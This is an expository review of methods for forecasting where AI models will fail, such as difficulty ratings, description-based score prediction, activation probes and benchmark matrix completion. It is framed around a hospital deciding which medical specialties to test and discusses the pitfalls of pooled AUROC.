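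The shortage of hard questions matters more now than when the study began. All 15 models date from before March 2025, and today's best models would probably succeed on many more of the level-5 questions, leaving the assessor few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for questions that now get the top rating. These rubrics would be difficult to check, because the human raters already lacked the expertise to judge some of the hardest questions.

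The age of the models is an easier problem to fix, because anyone can run a new model on the same questions. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave similar profiles. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 also shows gains in reasoning over standard models, but gives no figures for it.

Zhou and colleagues also included only questions with an objective answer, and removed about 12% of those because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These filters made the results cleaner but excluded the kind of question that arises where guidelines are immature. A good forecast on these benchmarks therefore offers little reassurance about specialties where experts disagree.

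For the hospital, the biggest limitation is the breadth of the knowledge scales. A single scale for applied science covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most of engineering. If a cardiology question and a nephrology question have the same ratings, they get the same forecast, even if the model learned from far less text about kidneys. ADeLe can identify a specialty whose questions are more demanding, but it will usually miss one where the model knows less. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that others could extend them, and the hospital could add one for each specialty. Alternatively, it could combine the ratings with document counts.

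## Forecasting difficulty from the task text alone

The hospital can rate what its questions demand only after someone has written them. A forecast from a short description of the test would come earlier and take less work. Park and colleagues tested such forecasts on PRECOG, their collection of 2,290 descriptions of AI tests paired with scores from published papers. Two later studies predicted the difficulty of individual tasks without using any results for those tasks.

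### Forecasting a score from a description

A language model wrote each description from the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the test. Each description covered the task, the source of the data, the prompt, the scoring and anything that might make the test hard, such as the number of answer options. Park and colleagues checked 30 of the descriptions and found no test names or results left in them. GPT-5 then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

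In the February 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5's predictions for 1,523 results from 2025 were off by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average. Two conventional statistical methods, which used a numerical summary of each description, were off by 21.2 and 21.4 points.

Even if GPT-5 remembered some of the results from its training, memory explains little of its success. Its error was almost the same (14.7 points) for papers from 2023 and 2024, which it was more likely to have seen. Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from papers that had just appeared in September 2025, and ran the forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 missed by 15.0 points, or 14.0 with web search, while guessing the average would have missed by 25.5.

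Human experts did worse than GPT-5 on the same descriptions. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each forecast 20 accuracies. Their forecasts were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for always guessing the average accuracy. Seven people are a small sample, and practice might have improved their forecasts.

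GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each forecast. Its error fell to 9.9 points when Park and colleagues kept only its high-confidence forecasts. In the September test, GPT-5 was more than 50% confident in 23 of the 79 forecasts, and it missed those by 9.3 points on average. The hospital could use these ratings to decide which forecasts to trust, but few might qualify.

The error varied little between kinds of test. A test could count in more than one category below.

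| Kind of test | Results | Average miss (points) | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 60 | 12.0 | 0.78 |
| Knowledge | 970 | 14.5 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning | 1,100 | 14.8 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 15.0 | 0.74 |
| Coding | 170 | 15.1 | 0.73 |
| Following instructions | 382 | 15.5 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 63 | 15.8 | 0.74 |

Errors were smallest for multilingual tests and largest for safety tests, but each category had only about 60 results. The correlation for safety was among the highest, so GPT-5 put safety tests in roughly the right order even though its predicted scores were further off. Park and colleagues suggest that mathematics and instruction-following were harder to forecast because those tests vary more in their design. BLEU translation scores were easier to forecast than most others, which may have reduced the errors on multilingual tests.

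These results are only indirectly relevant to the hospital's choice between specialties. The tests in PRECOG differ in format, scoring and length, which all give GPT-5 clues. Ten specialty tests in the same format would have nearly identical descriptions apart from the name of the specialty, so most of those clues would not help to rank them. Park and colleagues did not test how well GPT-5 ranks the parts of a single test, and GPT-5's average error does not measure this.

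The 2025 results also cover only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. GPT-5's predictions were off by 13.9 points for GPT-4 and 15.2 points for the newer GPT-4o. They may be worse for a model released last month, because GPT-5's training data contains nothing about it.

### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Running one AI agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, costs $350 to $500. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that cost by predicting how difficult each task would be. They also used SWE-bench Pro, which has harder bugs, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line work, and GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs run faster.

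Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues first fitted the item response theory formula to published results to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. For tests on a whole new benchmark, they calculated an agent's ability by adding a number for its model to a number for its scaffold.

They then used ridge regression to predict difficulty from features of the task. This method finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

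Σ (difficulty − b − w · features)² + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The last term penalises large weights, so the formula is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training tasks. Suppose it produces

difficulty = −2 + 0.6 × complexity of the solution − 0.4 × strength of the hints.

A new task with a complexity of 4 and a hint rating of 1 has a predicted difficulty of −2 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 0. An agent with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of solving it.

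The real formula used 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 12 of them, including how much specialist knowledge a task requires and how unusual it is, much as GPT-4o rated questions on 18 scales for Zhou and colleagues. GPT-5.4 explored each project's files and supplied the other three, such as the size of the code base. Ge and colleagues tried a numerical summary of the task and its reference solution as an alternative to ratings.

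The table gives AUROCs for two benchmarks, first with the formula fitted to other tasks in the same benchmark, then with it fitted only to the other three benchmarks. The baseline used each agent's or model's success rate on other tasks but treated all tasks alike. The last column is a ceiling because the formula was fitted to all the results, including those it had to predict.

| Test | Baseline | 15 ratings | Ceiling |
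|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| SWE-bench Pro, held out | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| GSO, held out | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The ratings beat the baseline every time but were far below the ceiling. Ge and colleagues describe their forecasts for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate. Adding the numerical summary to the ratings slightly improved forecasts for new tasks in these two benchmarks but worsened them for the held-out benchmarks.

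Information beyond the problem statement improved the ratings, but the gain varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement had an AUROC of 0.786. This rose to 0.797 with information about the project's files, 0.833 with the tests that check a solution, and 0.845 with the reference solution. On GSO, the reference solution alone added 0.046, more than the files and tests together. On Terminal-Bench, all three sources together added only 0.010.

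The most useful information is therefore the hardest to get early, because someone has to solve the task first. For the hospital, the closest equivalent to a reference solution is an ideal answer written by a doctor, with a marking scheme. By the time its doctors had written these for all ten specialties, the hospital would have done most of the work of testing.

### What a pooled AUROC rewards

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, showed that a forecaster can get a high AUROC in this kind of study without knowing anything about the tasks. The problem arises when researchers pool the results of many agents. AUROC then compares a random success, by agent a on task t, with a random failure, by agent a′ on task t′. If θ is an agent's ability and d is a task's predicted difficulty,

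AUROC = P(θₐ − dₜ > θₐ′ − dₜ′) = P(θₐ − θₐ′ > dₜ − dₜ′),

with ties counting as half. If the forecaster gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side of the last inequality is zero, and

AUROC = P(θₐ > θₐ′).

This is the chance that the successful agent is the more capable of the two. More capable agents succeed more often, so this chance is above 50% whenever the agents differ in ability.

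A forecaster that knows which of two agents is stronger can reach an AUROC of 0.80 even if it predicts the same difficulty for every task. Suppose the strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and the weak one solves two of the same ten. Together they have ten successes and ten failures, which form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The forecaster ranks 64 pairs correctly, because the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one. It ranks the 4 pairs where the reverse is true incorrectly. In the other 32 pairs, both results belong to the same agent, so the forecaster ties them and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80.

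Krsteski and Meyer measured the effect on results from 497 agents and 17 benchmarks:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The difficulty fitted to the results | 0.937 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| The difficulty of another task, chosen at random | 0.610 |

Even with random task difficulties, the forecaster scored well above 0.5 because it still had information about which agents were strong. With benchmark averages it scored 0.806, although these averages cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

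Ge and colleagues' AUROCs have the same weakness, but comparing them with the paper's baseline for new tasks largely corrects for it. That baseline also uses each agent's strength and no information about the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.718 and the ratings scored 0.840, so the ratings added about 0.12.

The correction is less reliable for held-out benchmarks. There the baseline used each model's success rate on the other three benchmarks and ignored the scaffold, so a good model with results only on a very hard benchmark would look weak. The fitted abilities account for task difficulty and scaffold quality, so part of the gain may come from better estimates of the agents' abilities. The results support this suspicion, because the ratings' advantage over the baseline was larger on held-out benchmarks (0.125 and 0.106) than on new tasks from familiar ones (0.087 and 0.060), although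 held-out benchmarks should be harder to forecast. A fairer baseline would use the fitted abilities and assign every task the same difficulty.

A more important problem for the hospital is that AUROC does not detect an error shared by every task in a benchmark. If the predicted difficulty of every GSO task were three units too low, all the GSO forecasts would be too optimistic, but their order and the AUROC would not change. Ge and colleagues' held-out test therefore cannot show whether their method would have identified GSO as the hardest of the four benchmarks. A similar method could rank nephrology questions well without showing that nephrology is one of the two weakest specialties.

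### Ranking tasks within 17 benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer measured the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty to keep agents' abilities from affecting the results. Their 5,230 tasks included coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work. They also rescaled the difficulties to give every benchmark the same average and spread, so a forecaster could not score better by knowing that one benchmark is harder than another.

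Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about each task. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read this reasoning and gave probabilities for each next token. From these, Krsteski and Meyer calculated the entropy at each point,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 when two tokens are equally likely and close to 0 when one is almost certain. The idea is that a model will be less certain how the reasoning continues when the task is hard. The rank correlations were:

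| What the forecast used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical summary of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full set also included entropy from four more models, the disagreements among the five, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the text. Its correlation on unseen benchmarks was weak, at 0.225. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, the most flexible one had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on unseen ones (0.130). Plain linear regression reached 0.295 on unseen benchmarks and put 60% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Its correlation varied widely between benchmarks (standard deviation 0.23), so it was probably of no use on some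 of them.

Some of a task's difficulty does not appear in its text. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified that the method predicted to be equally difficult, very close to average. Agents solved one only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that its description left out necessary information. They solved the other 72% of the time, and the audit had cited it as a task that models may have seen in training. Two examples prove little, but faulty questions and memorised answers would cause errors in any forecast based on the task text.

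Krsteski and Meyer made all benchmarks equally hard on average, which removed the differences that the hospital wants to predict. This was reasonable because they wanted to help designers choose tasks for a benchmark. Their result would help the hospital find the hardest questions within nephrology, but not determine whether nephrology is harder than cardiology.

Results from other agents predict difficulty much better than the task text does. Ge and colleagues also predicted how new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold would do on tasks that other agents had already tried. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions reached an AUROC of 0.930, close to the ceiling. Even a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task scored 0.852. Forecasts from the text are therefore mainly useful when nobody has run any agent on the tasks.

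### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some systems monitor an agent as it works to predict whether the current attempt will fail, with reported AUROCs as high as 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores can come almost entirely from identifying which tasks are hard.

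They give the example of two bugs that the same agent attempted ten times each, fixing one nine times and the other once. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUROC is 0.5, because they all have the same forecast. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks,

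where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. (Pairs that involve different models count as "across tasks".) In the researchers' main datasets, w was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure contained almost no information about single attempts. A forecaster that knew only how often each model failed each task reached 0.945 in one dataset. Systems that observed the first few steps of an attempt scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

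A pooled AUROC reflects differences among both agents and tasks, and the contribution of each varies by dataset. In a dataset with 17 models, predictions based only on which model made the attempt had an AUROC of 0.568, while predictions based only on the task's subject and its designers' difficulty rating had one of 0.826. The agents' abilities mattered more in Krsteski and Meyer's data, possibly because their agents ranged from 2023 models to 2026 ones.

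*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Bulut estimated each problem's difficulty from a model's other attempts at it, and this estimate predicted success on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers with an AUROC of 0.873. He also rebuilt a published method that uses a model's activations after the first four tokens of its answer. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem.

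This is a problem for stopping a failing agent early, but not for the hospital. Its choice between specialties depends on which tasks are hard for the model, and luck on single attempts should average out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that knowing which tasks are hard can be valuable. They simulated an agent with 500 coding tasks and a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. The agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, and 162 when it chose them using another model's success rates and the known token use of each task, updating its estimates after each attempt.

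### Reading the model before it answers

A forecaster who has the model's weights can estimate a question's difficulty from the model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (ICLR 2026) uses the activations after the model has read the question and before it writes anything. Unlike the interference score for pairs of concepts, this method needs the complete question.

The researchers gave each model thousands of problems in mathematics and hundreds in coding, marked the answers, and trained a probe on the results. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a chance of success. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning, the AUROCs in mathematics were:

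| Reasoning | Model's accuracy | Linear probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Each figure is for one model at one setting, averaged over three benchmarks. Differences between agents or between benchmarks can't inflate it, so an AUROC of 0.78 here is more impressive than the same figure from a study that pools them.

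The decline with more reasoning is less certain than the table suggests, because a third of each average comes from a competition with only 30 problems, and at the high setting the model got all but two of them right. But the same trend appeared on 2,975 other competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's forecasts and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increased. Probes may therefore be least useful for models that reason at length, which are the kind the hospital is most likely to buy.

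The same activations contained more information about what people find hard than about what the models find hard. Probes predicted how difficult students had found the competition problems with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. Human and model difficulty also diverged as GPT-OSS reasoned more, and the probes predicted its failures better than the students' results did. The hospital's doctors should therefore not assume that the questions they find hard are the ones a reasoning model will get wrong.

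*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) uses the probabilities a model gives to the words of the question, which can be obtained without access to its activations. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. The researchers expected models to misread sentences with unusual patterns of surprisal, and tested this on five sets of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions.

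For several larger models, simple measures such as the average probability of the words detected no errors on the hardest sets. The full set of surprisal and entropy measures did better on every set, most clearly for models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For larger models, knowing which words formed the idiom or metaphor also helped. The difficult phrase in a doctor's question is rarely marked, and to use these measures the hospital would need a provider that reveals the probabilities of the input words.

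### Single questions and whole specialties

Probes are well suited to deciding how to handle a single question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a system that used them to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning level, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On the MATH benchmark, the system matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS with high reasoning at about 30% of the cost. The hospital could use the same forecasts to choose which questions to send to its doctors.

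Choosing which specialties to test is harder because a probe learns from marked answers, and the hospital has those for only two of its ten specialties. It could train a probe on those two, but *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did not test whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. The direction Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia questions worked for other factual questions but hardly at all for mathematics.

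Averaging a probe's forecasts over many questions would remove much of the random error, but not an error that affects a whole specialty. Suppose a probe trained on cardiology forecasts average success rates of 80% in cardiology and 85% in nephrology, but the model actually gets 80% of cardiology questions and 60% of nephrology questions right. The probe could still separate easy nephrology questions from hard ones and have a good AUROC there, but it would wrongly rank nephrology as the model's stronger specialty. The hospital would have to mark some nephrology answers to detect the mistake.

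## Inferring untested scores from tested ones

A probe needs marked answers, but anyone can look up a model's published scores on other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise early evidence that scores on different tests are related. In 2023, Ye and colleagues predicted over 95% of the variation in results on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that a single number per model accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

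In 2024, Ruan and colleagues turned this regularity into a forecasting method called observational scaling laws. They summarise a model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks as a few capability numbers, then fit a formula that relates those numbers to success on another task, such as working as an agent. A forecaster can fit the formula to weaker models and use it to predict how well stronger ones will do on that task.

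In 2021, Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they called "accuracy on the line", in image recognition. They tested many classifiers on familiar images and on images from a changed source, such as satellite pictures from later years. On a suitably stretched scale, the two accuracies usually lay close to a straight line. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images. It was also weaker for tissue slides from a new hospital, which should worry a hospital group that relies on scores from elsewhere.

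### Filling in a table of scores

BenchPress, a method by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, can estimate a model's missing benchmark scores from whichever scores are available. It fills in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that contains only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%.

It first converts each percentage s into its logit, ln(s/(100 − s)). This reverses the item response theory formula, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. The logit spreads out scores that bunch together near 0% and 100%.

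The next step is to look for a simple pattern in the table. Here is an invented example with four models, with logits in brackets:

| Model | Science | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% (2) | 88% (2) | 73% (1) |
| B | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 73% (1) |
| C | 50% (0) | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) |
| D | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | ? |

A table has rank 2 if matrix factorisation, the method that Schram and colleagues used for languages, can reproduce it with two numbers per model and two per benchmark. In this example, a model's two numbers can be its science and coding logits. The two numbers for medicine are then the weights p and q in

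medicine = p × science + q × coding.

Model B gives p = 1. Model A gives 2 + 2q = 1, so q = −0.5, and model C is consistent with these weights. For model D, the medicine logit is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, which corresponds to a score of 50%.

Model D did at least as well as model B on both known tests. If each model had only one number for its overall strength, the forecast for D in medicine would have been at least as high as B's 73%. With a second number for each model, a model that is stronger overall can still have a lower forecast in one subject.

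Real scores never fit such a pattern exactly, so BenchPress finds the numbers that give the smallest squared errors on the known scores, with a penalty for large numbers. It also standardises each benchmark's logits and gives every model and benchmark an offset:

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. It fits the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

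Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the main factor in the completed table was general capability, which every benchmark depended on to a similar degree. The second factor separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. They used two factors because that number gave the most accurate forecasts of hidden scores. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no missing scores, but these blocks were small. One had 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. Two factors would explain more than half the variation in blocks of that size even if the scores were random, so the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence for using two factors.

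### How close the estimates come

To measure that accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median errors were:

| Method | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Average score on the benchmark | 10.0 |
| Observational scaling laws | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 3.5 |

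GPT-5.5 received the scores of five similar models before each forecast. It beat BenchPress only when it also received the names of the models and benchmarks, so it may have recalled published results. The comparison is a little unfair to observational scaling laws, which need a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider these laws better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

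BenchPress's advantage was smaller on scores from HELM, an independent leaderboard. Its median error there was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median score.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the others. They found GPQA Diamond (science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The median error with these five was 3.93 points, which is somewhat too low. It counts the five known scores as forecasts with no error, and these could make up as much as 16% of the total. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five using the scores they were trying to predict.

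A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, each from a table containing only models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress was given one score of the new model, 4.8 when it was given five and 2.6 when it was given ten. These medians again count known scores as perfect forecasts, which greatly lowers the error for models with few published scores. Grok 3 Beta had 21, so with ten known, its median error of 0.5 points is about the smallest of its 11 real errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79, and its error fell only from 9.1 points with one known score to 7.0 with five and 5.7 with ten. The first few scores clearly help, but the real improvement from five to ten is probably much smaller than the drop in the medians.

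### Benchmarks that are hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seven possible reasons why some benchmarks are harder to predict than others. Three held up on both error measures they used. Errors were larger when models' scores on the benchmark varied widely, when few models had taken it, and when no other benchmark tracked it closely. Removing every other benchmark on the same topic made no detectable difference. The hospital would therefore need other models' results on the nephrology benchmark to forecast a score on it, but would not need results from other kidney benchmarks.

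They also looked for the single benchmark that best predicts each of the others. For 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could check, the correlation with the best predictor was at least 0.85. The five with the weakest correlations were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (OLMES suite) | Safety | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| MRCR v1 | Finding details in long texts | 0.68 | 4.9 |
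| HealthBench | Conversations about health | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading document images | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Using software functions | 0.85 | 11.4 |

The correlations are absolute values, and the errors are for the same models that the researchers used to fit each formula. The list includes a health benchmark, HealthBench, which is bad news for the hospital. HealthBench's error is still small, possibly because models' scores on it are close together, in which case even a poor forecast would be close to the true score.

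Some of the high correlations are unreliable. The correlation between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, was 0.99, but it came from only five models, all among the strongest. With so few models and over a hundred benchmarks, some pairs will correlate strongly by chance.

BenchPress also estimates how reliable each forecast is, based on the amount of relevant data and whether other methods agree. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of forecasts it rated most reliable. But the ranges that contained the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide. A forecast of 70% would have a range of roughly 56% to 84%, which is too wide to separate two specialties that differ by 15 points.

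### Transfer to new kinds of test

BenchPress uses a benchmark's total score, whereas *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 individual questions from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills each question requires, and the researchers grouped these into 100, such as using the quadratic formula or keeping to a word limit. A small neural network then estimated how well each model had mastered each skill.

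On familiar benchmarks, this meant a new model could be tested with far fewer questions. Before the model answered any questions, forecasts of its benchmark scores were off by 9.5 points on average. After it answered 20 questions, each chosen based on its previous answers, they were off by 6.1 points. Counting the right answers to 100 random questions gave an error of 10.7 points.

The method failed on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.72 on new questions from the five benchmarks, but dropped to 0.469 when Arda and colleagues trained it on three of them and tested it on the other two. The 0.469 is worse than it looks, because pooling the results of many models usually raises AUROC.

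The two held-out benchmarks were MuSR, which consists of puzzles told as stories, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. Arda and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a model for each question:

| How the model was chosen | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Always the strongest model | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| By skill forecasts | 47.0% | 41.0% |

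Arda and colleagues regard MuSR as a success because its skills overlap with those in one training benchmark. But always using the strongest model would have worked almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that knowledge of skills carried over. On IFEval, the forecasts did worse than random choice. Fourteen of IFEval's 62 skills had no training questions, but only 23% of its questions needed any of those 14, so the missing skills explain only part of the failure.

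Transfer worked much better within one subject. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated them for 41 models. They used each of three mathematics benchmarks to predict answers on the other two. Average AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across the six combinations. They calculated AUROC separately for each model so that differences in strength between models could not inflate it.

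However, the baselines in that study were very weak. A model's overall accuracy and a standard one-ability formula both had an AUROC of 0.50, because they gave every new question the same difficulty. A simple rating of how hard each question looks would have been a fairer baseline. Two of the three benchmarks are also versions of the same test, MMLU. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method within physics, chemistry and computer science, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79. They did not predict results in one subject from another, such as chemistry from mathematics, which would be closer to predicting nephrology from cardiology.

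These results suggest that skill profiles transfer when the new test needs much the same skills as the old ones. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings lost less accuracy on held-out benchmarks, perhaps because their scales are broad enough that most new questions resemble some old ones.

### Weak areas that models share

If all models were weak in the same subdomains, the hospital could copy its forecast from models that others have already tested. *NatureBench* (2026) allows a check across six scientific fields. It gave twelve AI agents 90 research problems from papers in Nature journals, without the original method, and compared their results with the published ones. Averaged over the agents, the results were:

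| Field | Tasks | Matched the paper | Beat it by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 55% | 0% |
| Cellular omics (molecular data on cells) | 31 | 39% | 17% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 39% | 9% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26% | 17% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 25% | 2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 18% | 3% |

The agents mostly did worst in the same fields. For ten of the twelve agents, ranking the fields by share of papers matched gave an order whose rank correlation with the average order was between 0.71 and 1.00. Biomedical modelling was one of the two weakest fields for ten of the twelve agents, so testing each agent there would usually have revealed a real weakness.

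The order depends on the standard of success, though. Relational reasoning was the easiest field in which to match a published result, but no agent clearly beat one on any of the field's five tasks. The scores are also relative to what human researchers achieved, so a field could look hard for every agent because its published methods were already very good.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on individual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. These rates were about double the baseline or higher, and agreement was greater among more accurate models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the sizes of their errors on the same questions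 correlated at about 0.65. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

There are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models had nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini deviated least, and their patterns correlated only weakly with each other (0.12) and with those of the eight (below 0.20). This may be partly because they had fewer large deviations to compare. But if the hospital buys one of the best models, weaker models could be a poor guide to its remaining faults.

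### A failing specialty inside a good forecast

A forecast of a model's total score can be accurate even when the model does badly on one part of the test. Suppose a medical benchmark has equal numbers of questions from ten specialties, and BenchPress predicts a total of 80%. The model gets 80% right in each of nine specialties but only 34% in nephrology. Its total is 75.4%, so the forecast is off by 4.6 points. That is the same as BenchPress's median error, so it would not alert a hospital to the model's weakness in nephrology.

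When accuracy drops in one specialty, the total score falls by that drop multiplied by the specialty's share of the questions. If accuracy in a specialty with 2% of the questions fell from 80% to zero, the total would fall by only 1.6 points.

Errors in different parts can also cancel out in a pooled score. Arda and colleagues give an example from IRTNet, a rival to their own method. Across the 3,811 models, its predictions of the pooled score on all five benchmarks correlated with the true scores at 0.993, but its predictions for IFEval alone correlated at 0.718. One benchmark supplied 61% of the questions, and IRTNet often overestimated a model on one benchmark and underestimated it on another.

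*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that methods such as BenchPress discard the results on individual questions. To forecast scores by specialty, the hospital would need a table with a column for each specialty. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses such a table for the 57 subjects of MMLU. It predicts a new model's remaining scores from its scores in 1 to 15 subjects.

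With such a table for medicine, the hospital could test the two specialties whose scores best predict the other eight, instead of the two it guesses are weakest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that well-chosen benchmarks predicted the rest much better than random ones did. The method would work for weaknesses that follow a pattern seen in other models. If the hospital's model were the only one that did badly in nephrology, its scores in the two tested specialties would not reveal this.

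## Uneven performance of frontier models and the explanations offered

Instead of relying on test scores, the hospital could ask its doctors where they expect the model to fail, but people have had mixed success at predicting this.

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing new products, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. On a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Morris and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the line between tasks AI could and could not do did not match how hard the tasks seemed to people. But the researchers used only one task designed to be beyond GPT-4 and did not ask consultants to forecast where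 it would fail, so the experiment shows misplaced trust but does not measure how well consultants can predict failure.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou compared how difficult people thought questions were with the errors models made. Models did fail more often on questions that people expected to be hard, but they also made errors on the easiest ones, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Also in 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people's expectations of a model change after they see it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers had made people too confident.

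In newer studies, GPT-5 forecast benchmark scores more accurately than experts did, and students' difficulties predicted one model's failures less accurately the longer the model reasoned.

### Four explanations

Another possible explanation is that models improve fastest at tasks whose results a program can check, as Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method works well for coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

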